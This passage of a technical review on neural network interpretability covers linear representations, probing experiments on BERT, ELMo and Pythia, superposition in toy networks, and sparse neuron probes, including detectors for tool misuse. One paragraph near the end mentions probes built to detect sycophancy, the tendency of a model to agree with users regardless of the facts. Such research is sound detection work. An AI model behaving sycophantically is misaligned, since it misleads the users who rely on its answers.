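Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, turned the idea into an explicit hypothesis about networks as models of human intuition. He rejected the view that a single unit means roughly what a word means. He argued that units perform only simple arithmetic, so a network whose units also had simple meanings would be too weak for tasks like answering questions, and concepts therefore had to be complex patterns over many units. In one network of the time, which turned verbs into their past tense,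 "go" was a pattern over a very large number of fine-grained phonetic features. But the researchers had chosen those features themselves, so such networks showed that distributed representations could work but left open whether training would produce them.

The modern version of the view is the linear representation hypothesis, which adds that the patterns combine by simple addition. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as

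$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i,$$

where $h$ is the activation vector and $c_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th concept that the network is representing.

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors from the claim that a weighted sum can recover each feature. It proves that even if both hold, the number of features a layer can store may be exponential in its number of neurons, which is superposition on a large scale. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from Park and colleagues, in which a direction represents a yes-or-no attribute if moving the model's activation vector along it makes the attribute more probable. Some features also need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features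 Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) cites a small transformer that tracked a set of probabilities using a fractal arrangement of points, which cannot fit on a line. Many researchers therefore allow a concept to occupy a small subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few directions.

None of these definitions mentions neurons. The equation above still holds if every $c_i$ has a single nonzero entry, so that each concept has its own neuron. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of versions that differ in which representations count as the same. If a layer and its rotation count as the same, a concept in one neuron can't be distinguished from a concept spread over all of them. To distinguish them, we have to count the nonzero coordinates of each direction as well as the directions.

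### Part of speech in ten dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, counted both. They studied BERT-base, whose layers output 768 coordinates, and ELMo, an earlier recurrent language model whose layers output 1,024.

Hernandez and Andreas counted directions with a rank-limited probe. It multiplies the activation vector by a matrix with $d$ rows, which gives $d$ weighted sums of the coordinates, and a small neural network predicts the label from these sums. The matrix and the network are trained together, so training, unlike PCA, can find the $d$ directions that best predict the label. They trained a new probe for every $d$ from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and so on, and reported the smallest $d$ with held-out accuracy within five percentage points of the best achievable.

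The probes had three tasks on English text: labeling each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as "plural noun"; labeling the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as a verb and its subject, again with 45 options; and finding which word in the sentence a given word depends on. Each task had a control version with arbitrary labels, to test whether a probe was powerful enough to fit any set of labels using only a few dimensions. In the part-of-speech control, for instance, the label depended only on the identity of the word, not on grammar.

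| Layer | Part of speech | Control | Grammatical relation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo 1 | 93%, 5 dims | 88%, 256 dims | 93%, 3 dims | 40%, 512 dims |
| BERT 1 | 84%, 5 dims | 80%, 128 dims | 88%, 6 dims | 43%, 256 dims |
| BERT 8 | 88%, 7 dims | 75%, 256 dims | 90%, 5 dims | 25%, 64 dims |
| BERT 12 | 85%, 10 dims | 68%, 256 dims | 88%, 6 dims | 20%, 24 dims |

In every layer they tested, the real labels for part of speech and grammatical relation needed ten dimensions or fewer, while the controls usually needed far more. The control in the last row needed only 24, but this is weak evidence against the pattern because the probe barely learned that control, and it is easy to come within five points of 20 percent accuracy.

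Finding the word that another word depends on was an exception. It took 11 to 21 dimensions and its control took 7 to 23, so we can learn little about grammar from the task's low count. Hernandez and Andreas suspect that the control was too easy, since it used only three labels and the neural network could have memorised the right one for each word.

Because the probe contains a neural network, the few dimensions it finds might hold the labels in a curved arrangement. To check, the researchers replaced the neural network with a linear classifier that used the same number of dimensions. At layer 8 of BERT, accuracy on part of speech fell only from 88 to 87 percent, so a linear classifier could recover most of the information.

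They also tested whether BERT uses these dimensions. They found three dimensions that distinguish kinds of verb and four that distinguish kinds of noun, and removed one set or the other from BERT's final layer. Each set makes up less than 1 percent of the layer's dimensions. They then masked a word in sentences like "The author that the senators hurt is okay" and had BERT fill it in. Removing the noun dimensions weakened BERT's preference for "author" over "authors" but hardly changed its choice between "is" and "are". Removing the verb dimensions instead weakened its preference for "is" over "are" and hardly affected the choice of noun. BERT still predicted nouns where the sentence needed one. The probability it gave them fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 without the noun dimensions, and did not fall without the verb dimensions. But only BERT's output step comes after the final layer, so the experiment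 can't show whether earlier layers use similar subspaces.

### Counting coordinates

A ten-dimensional subspace might involve just ten of BERT's 768 coordinates or all of them. To find out which, Hernandez and Andreas took a trained ten-dimensional probe and removed coordinates from its input one at a time. At each step, they set each remaining coordinate to zero separately, measured the probe's accuracy, and permanently removed the coordinate whose absence reduced accuracy the least. They continued until no coordinates were left.

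The probe needed more than half of the coordinates to stay within five points of its best accuracy. Every layer could drop to 512 coordinates without much loss on part of speech, but some loss began immediately on grammatical relations. Accuracy fell faster in layers 8 and 12 than in earlier layers. The researchers suggest this may be because grammatical information spreads out as the network processes it.

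The contrast between five to ten directions and several hundred coordinates may be weaker evidence for the distributed view than it looks, because the number of coordinates could be much too high. The search was greedy. It took the best single step each time and never reconsidered, so it could have missed a smaller set of coordinates that works well together. Hernandez and Andreas acknowledge this and call their count an upper bound.

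They also never refitted the probe after a removal. The hundred weak neurons from earlier show how much this can matter. Suppose each neuron averages 0 for one class and 0.4 for the other, with independent noise of spread 1. A probe that adds up all hundred is 98 percent accurate with its cut-off at 20, halfway between the average totals of 0 and 40. Setting half of the neurons to zero lowers the second class's average total to 20. That is now at the cut-off, so the probe gets half of that class wrong and overall accuracy falls to 75 percent. Moving the cut-off to 10 would raise it to 92 percent, so most of the drop came from keeping the old cut-off.

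The original training also had no penalty for using extra coordinates, unlike the training of Radford and colleagues' sentiment probe. Without such a penalty, a rank-limited probe will spread its weights over many coordinates even when a few would be enough.

### Thirty-five coordinates

A year earlier, *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) reached a much lower count with a probe that avoids the refitting problem. The paper studied grammatical attributes such as tense, number and case in 36 languages, using the final layer of a multilingual version of BERT.

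For each value of an attribute, such as past or present, their probe fits a Gaussian distribution with its own average vector and covariance matrix. It classifies a word by comparing how probable the word's vector is under each distribution. Because the distributions are Gaussian, the full fit already contains the averages and covariances for any subset of coordinates, so one fit provides a probe for every subset. For example, a probe for coordinates 12 and 40 uses those two entries of each average vector and the matching rows and columns of each covariance matrix. With neural network probes, the same search would take about 38,400 training runs for a single attribute.

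The researchers started with no coordinates and repeatedly added the one that most improved predictions on validation data, stopping at 50. On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 coordinates captured most of what the probe could find about an attribute. For fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough. For English tense, two BERT coordinates largely separated past from present. Using the full vector instead of 50 coordinates improved accuracy little or not at all.

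That last finding is weaker than it sounds. Real activations don't follow Gaussian distributions closely, and the probe's estimate of how much information it had found often began to fall as the researchers added coordinates, so they reported the best result from any smaller subset. The levelling-off may therefore partly reflect the probe's inability to use more coordinates, even if those coordinates contain additional information.

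### Why the two counts differ

The figures of 35 and several hundred aren't directly comparable, because the two studies measured different things. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues in effect refitted their probe for each subset of coordinates, while Hernandez and Andreas measured how much damage a fixed probe could withstand. The first team probed one attribute at a time, and the second probed all 45 parts of speech at once. If tense, number and eight other attributes each used a different 35 coordinates, a probe for all of them would need 350. The first team also looked for the point of diminishing returns, while the second looked for accuracy within five points of the best. The two studies used different versions of BERT as well.

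Neither count is a true minimum, because both searches were greedy. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) builds on the Gaussian method and notes that the tightest estimate would require retraining the probe for every combination of neurons, which is infeasible. Still, given the lower count, the higher one is poor evidence that any single grammatical attribute needs half the layer.

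It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that BERT lines up grammar with its coordinates. Even a direction chosen at random gives some coordinates more weight than others, and a search will find those first. Suppose two classes differ along a random direction in a layer of 768 coordinates, with equal and independent noise in each coordinate and a total separation $D$ of 6. Choosing the coordinates with the largest shifts would typically give:

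| Coordinates used | Share of $D^2$ | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.7 | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.9 | 83% |
| 35 | 26% | 3.1 | 94% |
| 384 | 93% | 5.8 | 99.8% |
| 768 | 100% | 6.0 | 99.9% |

Thirty-five coordinates give 94 percent accuracy even though nothing in this layer aligns with the coordinates. They hold only a quarter of the squared separation between the two classes, but accuracy is already so high that the remaining coordinates can add little. So a small set of coordinates can be enough to tell the classes apart even when the direction is spread across the whole layer, as long as the classes are far apart.

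English tense is harder to explain this way. In the random layer, the best two coordinates would reach only about 69 percent. BERT's coordinates probably line up with tense to some degree, unless the total separation is far larger than 6.

These tests also provide less evidence about MLP neurons than the papers' wording suggests. The "neurons" that both papers select from BERT are residual coordinates, and even supporters of the single-neuron view would not expect concepts to line up with those.

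### A direction for sentiment

Sentiment allows a closer comparison with the single-neuron view because Radford and colleagues found it in one neuron. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformer.

They built simple reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". From each layer they took the residual stream vector at the adjective, and they searched these vectors for a sentiment direction in five ways:

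- the average positive vector minus the average negative one;
- the line between the centres of two clusters, found without labels;
- the weights of a logistic regression probe;
- the first principal component;
- distributed alignment search, which uses the model's output. It swaps the component along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative review, and adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

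In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.024 with any of them. This suggests that the methods were all approximating the same direction, although reviews this simple differ in little besides sentiment, which makes the direction easy to find.

A better test is whether a direction fitted to template reviews also works on real ones. The researchers took pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film review sentences labelled by sentiment, and swapped the component along the direction in one layer of a Pythia model. With the direction from distributed alignment search, the swap reversed the model's judgement 53.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.8 percent for the logistic regression direction and 0.6 percent for a random direction. So a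 direction that is good for detecting sentiment may be much less effective for changing it. Searching for two or three dimensions instead of one gave worse results on real reviews, which is some evidence that one dimension is enough.

Tigges and colleagues then removed the sentiment direction from Pythia-2.8b's activations by replacing the component along it with its average value at every token and every layer. They used Treebank examples that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. It fell to 62 percent (chance is 50 percent), while removing random directions changed it by less than 1 percentage point. The later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), adds a test on full-length IMDB reviews, where accuracy fell from 100 to 57 percent.

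Choosing only examples that the model got right makes the fall in accuracy look somewhat larger, since any disturbance could then only lower the score, but the random directions show that this effect is small. About three-quarters of the model's accuracy above chance depended on the sentiment direction, and the rest must come from elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues wonder whether they found one universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several more specific ones.

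Some of the information was also at commas, which have no sentiment of their own. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy from 100 to 82 percent. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation that follows it, so a probe applied only to the emotional words would miss some of what the model uses.

The sentiment directions put weight on many coordinates of the residual stream. This is compatible with a single sentiment neuron, because an MLP neuron writes to the residual stream through its own row of output weights, which usually has many nonzero entries. Even if one MLP neuron computed sentiment by itself, its output would be a direction spread over many coordinates. Tigges and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left individual neurons mostly to future work, so their experiments don't show how many neurons write to the sentiment direction.

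### An argument from architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the design of transformers forces them to hold concepts in a form that can be read with a weighted sum, even though the networks are deep and nonlinear. When an attention head copies information from one token to another, it applies a linear map to the residual stream. The final step, which turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token, is also linear. Any concept that passes through one of these steps therefore has to be in a form that a linear map can extract.

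Their proof is short. Suppose a later step reads a concept with weights $w$, and it must get the same value in two contexts, such as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower". If the activation vectors are $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

$$w^\top h_1 = w^\top h_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w^\top (h_1 - h_2) = 0.$$

The two vectors can differ in any direction at right angles to $w$, but they must have the same component along $w$. The information the step reads therefore lies along the same direction in every context. Under this argument, the information can span up to $K - 1$ dimensions for a variable with $K$ values, or one for a yes-or-no variable.

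The proof assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Saurez and colleagues define the features it covers as those that a linear step can decode, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that definition. The argument therefore depends mainly on the empirical claim that transformers pass most of their useful information through such steps.

To test that claim, they trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97, and replaced its linear output step with a small neural network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy on held-out problems, but in some training runs a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20 percent. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, a solution common in ordinary transformers, and the linear probe succeeded. So a network with a nonlinear output step can work without linear structure,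 though it sometimes develops it anyway.

A separate result suggests that linear structure is not an accident of a particular training run. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes a theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to text. Under certain conditions, either all of these models have such linear properties or none do.

The architectural argument does not fully cover the middle of the network. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out how attention heads choose which tokens to read from, which depends on products of activations. It also leaves out concepts that no single weighted sum can read but that MLP layers could decode using their nonlinearity. The argument does not favour spread-out directions over single neurons either, because it requires only that some set of weights $w$ reads the concept, and all but one of those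 weights could be zero.

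## The case that small groups of neurons share concepts

Small groups of neurons are a middle case between a single neuron and a direction that uses the whole layer. Many researchers expect to find such groups because of superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Features can share neurons because any one token involves only a few features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) assumes that there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features.

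### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues used toy networks to find out when sharing pays off. Each network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter vector $h$ and then tries to recover the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared differences between $x$ and $x'$, weighted by each feature's importance.

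In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number. It can keep feature 1 and drop feature 2, or it can store both in opposite directions with $W = [1, -1]$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The two outputs are ReLU$(h)$ and ReLU$(-h)$. If $x$ is (0.8, 0), $h$ is 0.8 and the outputs are (0.8, 0). If $x$ is (0, 0.6), $h$ is −0.6 and the outputs are (0, 0.6). In both cases the outputs match the inputs exactly. The network fails only when both features are active. For (0.8, 0.6), $h$ is 0.2 and the outputs are (0.2, 0).

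Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. Dropping feature 2 and always guessing its average gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing gives $p^2/3$, because errors occur only when both features are active.

| How often each feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
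| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing neurons is worse for features that are always active, but about a hundred times better for features that are active 1 percent of the time. As the probability $p$ that a feature is active falls, the error from ignoring the feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$, but the error from clashes between features active at the same time shrinks with $p^2$.

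The ReLU is essential because without it the outputs would be $h$ and $-h$, so a value of 0.8 for feature 1 would also produce −0.8 for feature 2. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. Such a network keeps only the most important features, much as PCA keeps the largest components.

### Five features in two dimensions

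Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If feature 1 has the value 1 and the others are zero, reading along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The last four values are interference. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the other two. But the bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, and it would erase feature 1 if its value were below 0.31. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes this as a general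 trade-off, in which a nonlinear decoder can suppress rare, small interference but shrinks the values it is meant to recover. A probe for a yes-or-no label can filter interference more simply, by setting its cut-off above 0.31.

When Elhage and colleagues varied how rare and how important a feature was, the networks switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

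### From overlapping directions to small groups

The toy networks explain why directions might overlap, but not why each direction would involve only a few neurons, because the entries of $h$ have no nonlinearity of their own. MLP neurons do have one, which is some reason to expect features to line up with them. MLP neurons also have to compute features, not just store them. The 2026 review cites a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, computing the answers requires a wider layer than storing them.

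Suppose a layer has 9 neurons, and each feature adds one unit of activation to three of them. The layer can have 12 such features without any two sharing more than one neuron. When only one feature is active, the activations of its three neurons sum to 3, while the sum for any other feature's three neurons is 0 or 1. A cut-off of 2.5 on these sums therefore identifies the active feature without error. A single neuron can't do this, because each one takes part in four features. The sum for an inactive feature can pass the cut-off only if at least three other features are active at once.

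The number of triples grows quickly with layer size. A layer of 99 neurons can hold 1,617 features, with each neuron taking part in 49 of them. If the features are equally common and occur one at a time, any given one of a neuron's features is present only 1 in 49 times that the neuron is active. The neuron's AUC for that feature is still 0.985, because only 48 of the other 1,616 features activate it. AUC is therefore as misleading here as it was for Shabalin and Piotrowski's phrases.

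### How to choose k neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for groups like these in real language models. They studied seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 MLP neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 MLP neurons. They probed for more than 100 features, including human and programming languages, parts of speech, capital letters, two-word phrases and facts about people, such as their occupation.

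The hard part of fitting a k-sparse probe is choosing the k neurons. One layer of the largest model has 16,384 neurons, which can form more than 700 billion different triples. The quickest method scores each neuron separately, for example by how much its average differs between the two classes, and keeps the top k. This can pick several neurons that carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues added two methods that consider neurons together:

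- Adaptive thresholding fits a probe, keeps the neurons with the largest weights, fits a new probe to those, and repeats the process with smaller and smaller k.
- Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons and proves that no other set fits the training data better. It is practical only for small k.

To save time, both methods start by discarding neurons whose average activations differ little between the classes. The proof of optimality therefore covers only the neurons that remain, and a neuron useful only for cancelling noise would probably be discarded. The researchers then fit a new logistic regression to the chosen neurons.

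They scored probes by F1, which combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, with recall, the share of true cases the probe finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

F1 reveals the problem in the 99-neuron example. A single neuron there has perfect recall but a precision of 2 percent, so its F1 is only 0.04. But F1 reveals the problem only if the test data include the other features that activate the neuron, and researchers usually don't know what those are.

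### "Social security" in three neurons

The experiment on two-word phrases ran into this problem. Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 snippets of text ending in the phrase and 8,000 ending in a word pair that contained only one of the phrase's words. They found many single neurons that separated the two sets of snippets almost perfectly.

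They then ran the models on a much wider range of text, and the same neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at its strongest responses would have been misleading in another way, because 16 of the top 20 in 10 billion tokens of training text were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Shabalin and Piotrowski later saw the same pattern in newer models.

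For "social security", the researchers found three neurons in one layer that responded to the phrase but mostly not to either word alone. Each neuron also responded to many other inputs, sometimes more strongly than to the phrase. The sum of the three activations, however, separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. This is because, as in the hypothetical triples, an unrelated input may strongly activate one of the neurons but rarely activates all three.

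Phrases are especially well suited to superposition because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so their features are never present together. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, only one of two overlapping features is present, and a cut-off can usually separate them. In simultaneous interference, both may be present, and the network has to respond the same way to "A alone" and "A with B" but differently to "B alone", which is much harder with a standard nonlinearity. Phrases cause only the alternating kind. They are also clearly present or absent, whereas detecting French text requires combining many weak clues.

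Proving superposition requires showing that there are more features than neurons, and nobody has counted the features. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more, since GPT-3 probably recognises more people's names than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). To check whether the phrases might lie along directions unrelated to the neurons, they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best of a set of random combinations of neurons. The individual neurons predicted the phrases better. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, as we would expect if they were filtering out interference.

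These results are good evidence that early layers store phrases in overlapping groups of neurons, but weaker evidence that the groups are as small as three. Three neurons are enough to distinguish a phrase, but the probes' loss kept falling as they used more neurons, until extra ones stopped helping. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the number of neurons at which this happened may be closer to the true size of a group.

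### Neurons for French and Go

Some features had their own neurons. The researchers expected this for the language or source of a text, because it affects the prediction of nearly every token and can occur alongside almost any other feature. They averaged each neuron's activations over a passage, searched for the neurons that best predicted its language or source, and then checked those neurons token by token. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one neuron responded to the word "return" in code written in Go, but not in other programming languages. Other neurons responded to French text or to documents from the US Patent Office.

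To test whether the models used these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one at zero and measured the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token. Zeroing a French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. The loss on text in other languages barely changed.

The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. One likely explanation is that larger models spread the processing of French across more neurons. But the researchers removed one neuron at a time, so the experiment can't show which other neurons were involved or how many.

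Even these neurons may not correspond exactly to a single feature. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. A neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues say that these neurons appear to be monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature, but that this is extremely hard to prove.

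### Larger models are sparser only on average

The researchers trained probes with k ranging from 256 down to 1 in all seven models to see how the number of neurons needed per feature changes with model size. On average, probes needed fewer neurons in larger models. The trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some of the simplest features of the text, probes needed the fewest neurons in the smallest models.

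Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. A larger model can learn rarer features and give some of them their own neurons, which makes those features easier to read with a small k. But it can also split a broad feature into specific ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons in the large model.

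### Superposition or composition

Splitting is one example of a wider problem with sparse probes. If a probe on one neuron does badly and a probe on several does well, superposition is one possible reason, but the concept may instead be composed of simpler ones that each have their own neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with athletes. Suppose five neurons each respond to players of a different sport, and each sport accounts for a fifth of the athletes in the data. Each neuron alone detects only a fifth of the athletes but has few false positives, so it has low recall and high precision. Together the five neurons detect all the athletes, though none of them is polysemantic. Researchers can recognise this case by checking which neurons are active together, because each athlete activates only one of the five, whereas "social security" activates all three of its neurons.

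That check fails when a concept is a combination of several properties. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer. Each is active whenever the concept is present but also for many other people, so it has high recall and low precision. The phrase neurons had the same profile. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to look at what else activates each neuron and judge whether those inputs share one meaning, which can be difficult. When Gurnee and colleagues looked more widely at the neurons they had found for types of athlete, most responded to anything about a particular sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

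For other features, no small group of neurons was enough. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, probes that used only a few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising as the probes used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached about 90 percent in the best layer. The researchers suspect that even the 1,024-neuron probe detected a general reaction to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

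### Small detectors for tool errors

Sparse probes have since been put to practical use. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) built detectors for three mistakes that language models make with tools such as search engines and code interpreters: calling a tool when none available is suitable, failing to call one they need, and calling the right tool with the wrong arguments. The detectors are logistic regressions fitted to the MLP neurons of six models, with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. One or two neurons were enough to detect missing calls and 2 to 16 were enough for unnecessary calls, but wrong arguments took about 128.

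The first two mistakes were easier to detect than they might sound, because Ke and colleagues excluded borderline prompts. They ran each prompt eight times and kept only those on which the model made the mistake every time or never.

These results show that a few neurons are enough to detect these errors, but not that the information is confined to them. In Qwen3-4B, the 45 neurons chosen by the researchers' method detected unnecessary calls with an AUC of 0.996, while random sets of 45 neurons from the same layers averaged 0.989. For wrong arguments, the 41 chosen neurons scored 0.780 and random sets of 41 averaged 0.748. The choice of neurons was also unstable. When the researchers refitted the probes and changed only the fitting algorithm's random seed, just 12 of the top 100 neurons stayed the same for unnecessary calls and 61 for wrong arguments.

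Many different small groups can therefore detect the same mistake, but none of them necessarily causes it. Changing the activations of the neurons with the largest probe weights affected the models' behaviour no more than the controls did. The researchers could control tool calls only with directions built from thousands of neurons.

### 151 inputs against 94,720

Ke and colleagues also compared a sparse probe with a dense one, meaning a linear probe that uses every coordinate. They used When2Tool, a benchmark that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. The probes predicted from a prompt whether the task needed a tool. The dense probe used the residual stream at the prompt's last token in every layer of Qwen3-4B, or 94,720 coordinates. The sparse probe used 151 MLP neurons. With the same 900 training prompts and 2,250 test prompts, the sparse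 probe reached an AUC of 0.934 and the dense probe 0.880.

The dense probe had about 105 weights for every training prompt, and it clearly overfitted. Its AUROC was 0.9998 on the training prompts, 0.12 higher than on the test prompts. But this difference doesn't show how much of the 0.054 gap between the two probes came from overfitting, because a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data.

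Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that overfitting caused less than half of the gap between Ke and colleagues' sparse and dense probes. Their own dense probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the same number of coordinates and training tasks, scored 0.948, higher than Ke and colleagues' sparse probe. When they varied the penalty on large weights, the usual protection against overfitting, by a factor of 100,000, the score stayed between 0.935 and 0.949. Doubling the training tasks from 450 to 900 added 0.012. With only 90 tasks, the probe scored 0.894, still higher than Ke and colleagues' dense probe with 900. If overfitting had a similar effect in both studies, it lowered Ke and colleagues' dense score by perhaps 0.01 to 0.02.

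The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in set-up. The two teams seem to have used different versions of the model, and perhaps different labels. Sun and colleagues marked a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one, while Ke and colleagues describe the benchmark's labels as the same for every model. One probe in the comparison also reads MLP neurons while the other reads residual coordinates, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Sparse probes didn't always do better, either. Ke and colleagues' sparse detector for wrong arguments beat an earlier dense one on the combined data, with 0.886 against 0.856, but did worse on two of the three sources in that data.

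The number of important inputs to a probe can also depend on the coordinates it is trained on. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained probes to detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. A probe trained on the model's raw activations had weights clustered around zero with no outliers, but a few weights stood out when the probe was trained on sparse autoencoder features.

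### Machine-written text in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, asked how many of BERT's coordinates are needed to tell machine-written text from human writing. BERT places a special token at the start of each text, and they took that token's vector from all 12 layers, which gave 9,216 coordinates. They call these coordinates neurons, but the vectors come from the residual stream. For each of six text generators, including GPT-2 and GPT-4, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by people.

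They fitted an L1 probe 15 times on different splits of the data and kept the coordinates it chose at least 12 times. This left 45 to 62 of the 9,216 coordinates per generator, or less than 1 percent. Probes limited to these coordinates reached 86.5 to 97.2 percent accuracy, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for probes on all of them. The selection was much more stable than in the tool study, although any two training sets shared most of their texts.

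A concept spread along a random direction would not produce this result. If the noise in each coordinate were independent and a probe on all 9,216 coordinates reached 98.8 percent accuracy, the best 60 would hold about 6 percent of the squared separation and reach only about 71 percent. So BERT's coordinates either line up with the difference between human and machine text or repeat much of the same information. Repetition is likely because each layer adds to the residual stream it receives and leaves much of it in place.

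Two further tests support this. In the first, Blicharz and Grunwald copied the selected coordinates from a machine-written text's vector into a human-written text's vector and checked whether a probe on all the coordinates changed its answer. The answer changed 10 to 16 times as often as when they copied the same number of random coordinates, but still for only 1 to 8 percent of texts. Their conclusion that the selected coordinates are sufficient to drive the probe's predictions therefore overstates the result. The test also altered only the probe's input, so it shows what the probe relies on, not what BERT does with the information. In the second test, they replaced the selected coordinates with their average values, and the probe's accuracy hardly fell, so the coordinates that the L1 probe had passed over were enough to classify most of the texts.

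## Whether a strong neuron means the others hold little

The coordinates that Blicharz and Grunwald selected in BERT worked well without holding much that the rest lacked, and the same can be true of a single strong neuron. Discussions of strong neurons often run together three claims:

- The neuron is sufficient, meaning that a readout from it alone is accurate.
- The neuron is necessary, meaning that accuracy falls a lot without it.
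- The neuron is the only place where the information lies, meaning that the other neurons hold little of it.

We test the first claim by measuring the accuracy of the neuron alone. The other two claims depend on the accuracy of the remaining neurons, which we compare with the accuracy of the whole layer to test necessity and with guessing to test the last claim.

### One strong neuron and 99 weak ones

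Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with independent noise. One neuron shifts by 2.8 standard deviations between two equally common classes, and each of the others shifts by 0.2. The squared separations $D^2$ add, so the 99 weak neurons together have $D^2 = 99 \times 0.2^2 = 3.96$, and the whole layer has $D^2 = 2.8^2 + 3.96 = 11.8$.

| Neurons used | Separation $D$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One weak neuron | 0.2 | 54% |
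| All 99 weak neurons | 2.0 | 84% |
| The strong neuron | 2.8 | 92% |
| All 100 neurons | 3.4 | 96% |

The strong neuron is sufficient for most purposes, since adding the other 99 raises accuracy by only 4 points. But the others also hold much of the information. Without the strong neuron they reach 84 percent, 12 points less than all 100 neurons together.

In a larger layer, the weak neurons can be even weaker. If 4,095 neurons each shifted by 0.05, any one alone would give 51 percent accuracy, and all of them together would give about 95 percent.

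The gain from adding the other neurons is even less informative when neurons share noise. Suppose a second neuron is an exact copy of the strong one, noise included. Each gives 92 percent accuracy alone, and the two together still give 92 percent. Adding a neuron that carried no information would also leave accuracy at 92 percent, so we can't tell from a small gain whether the other neurons carry no information or the same information as the strong one.

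### Removing the sentiment neuron

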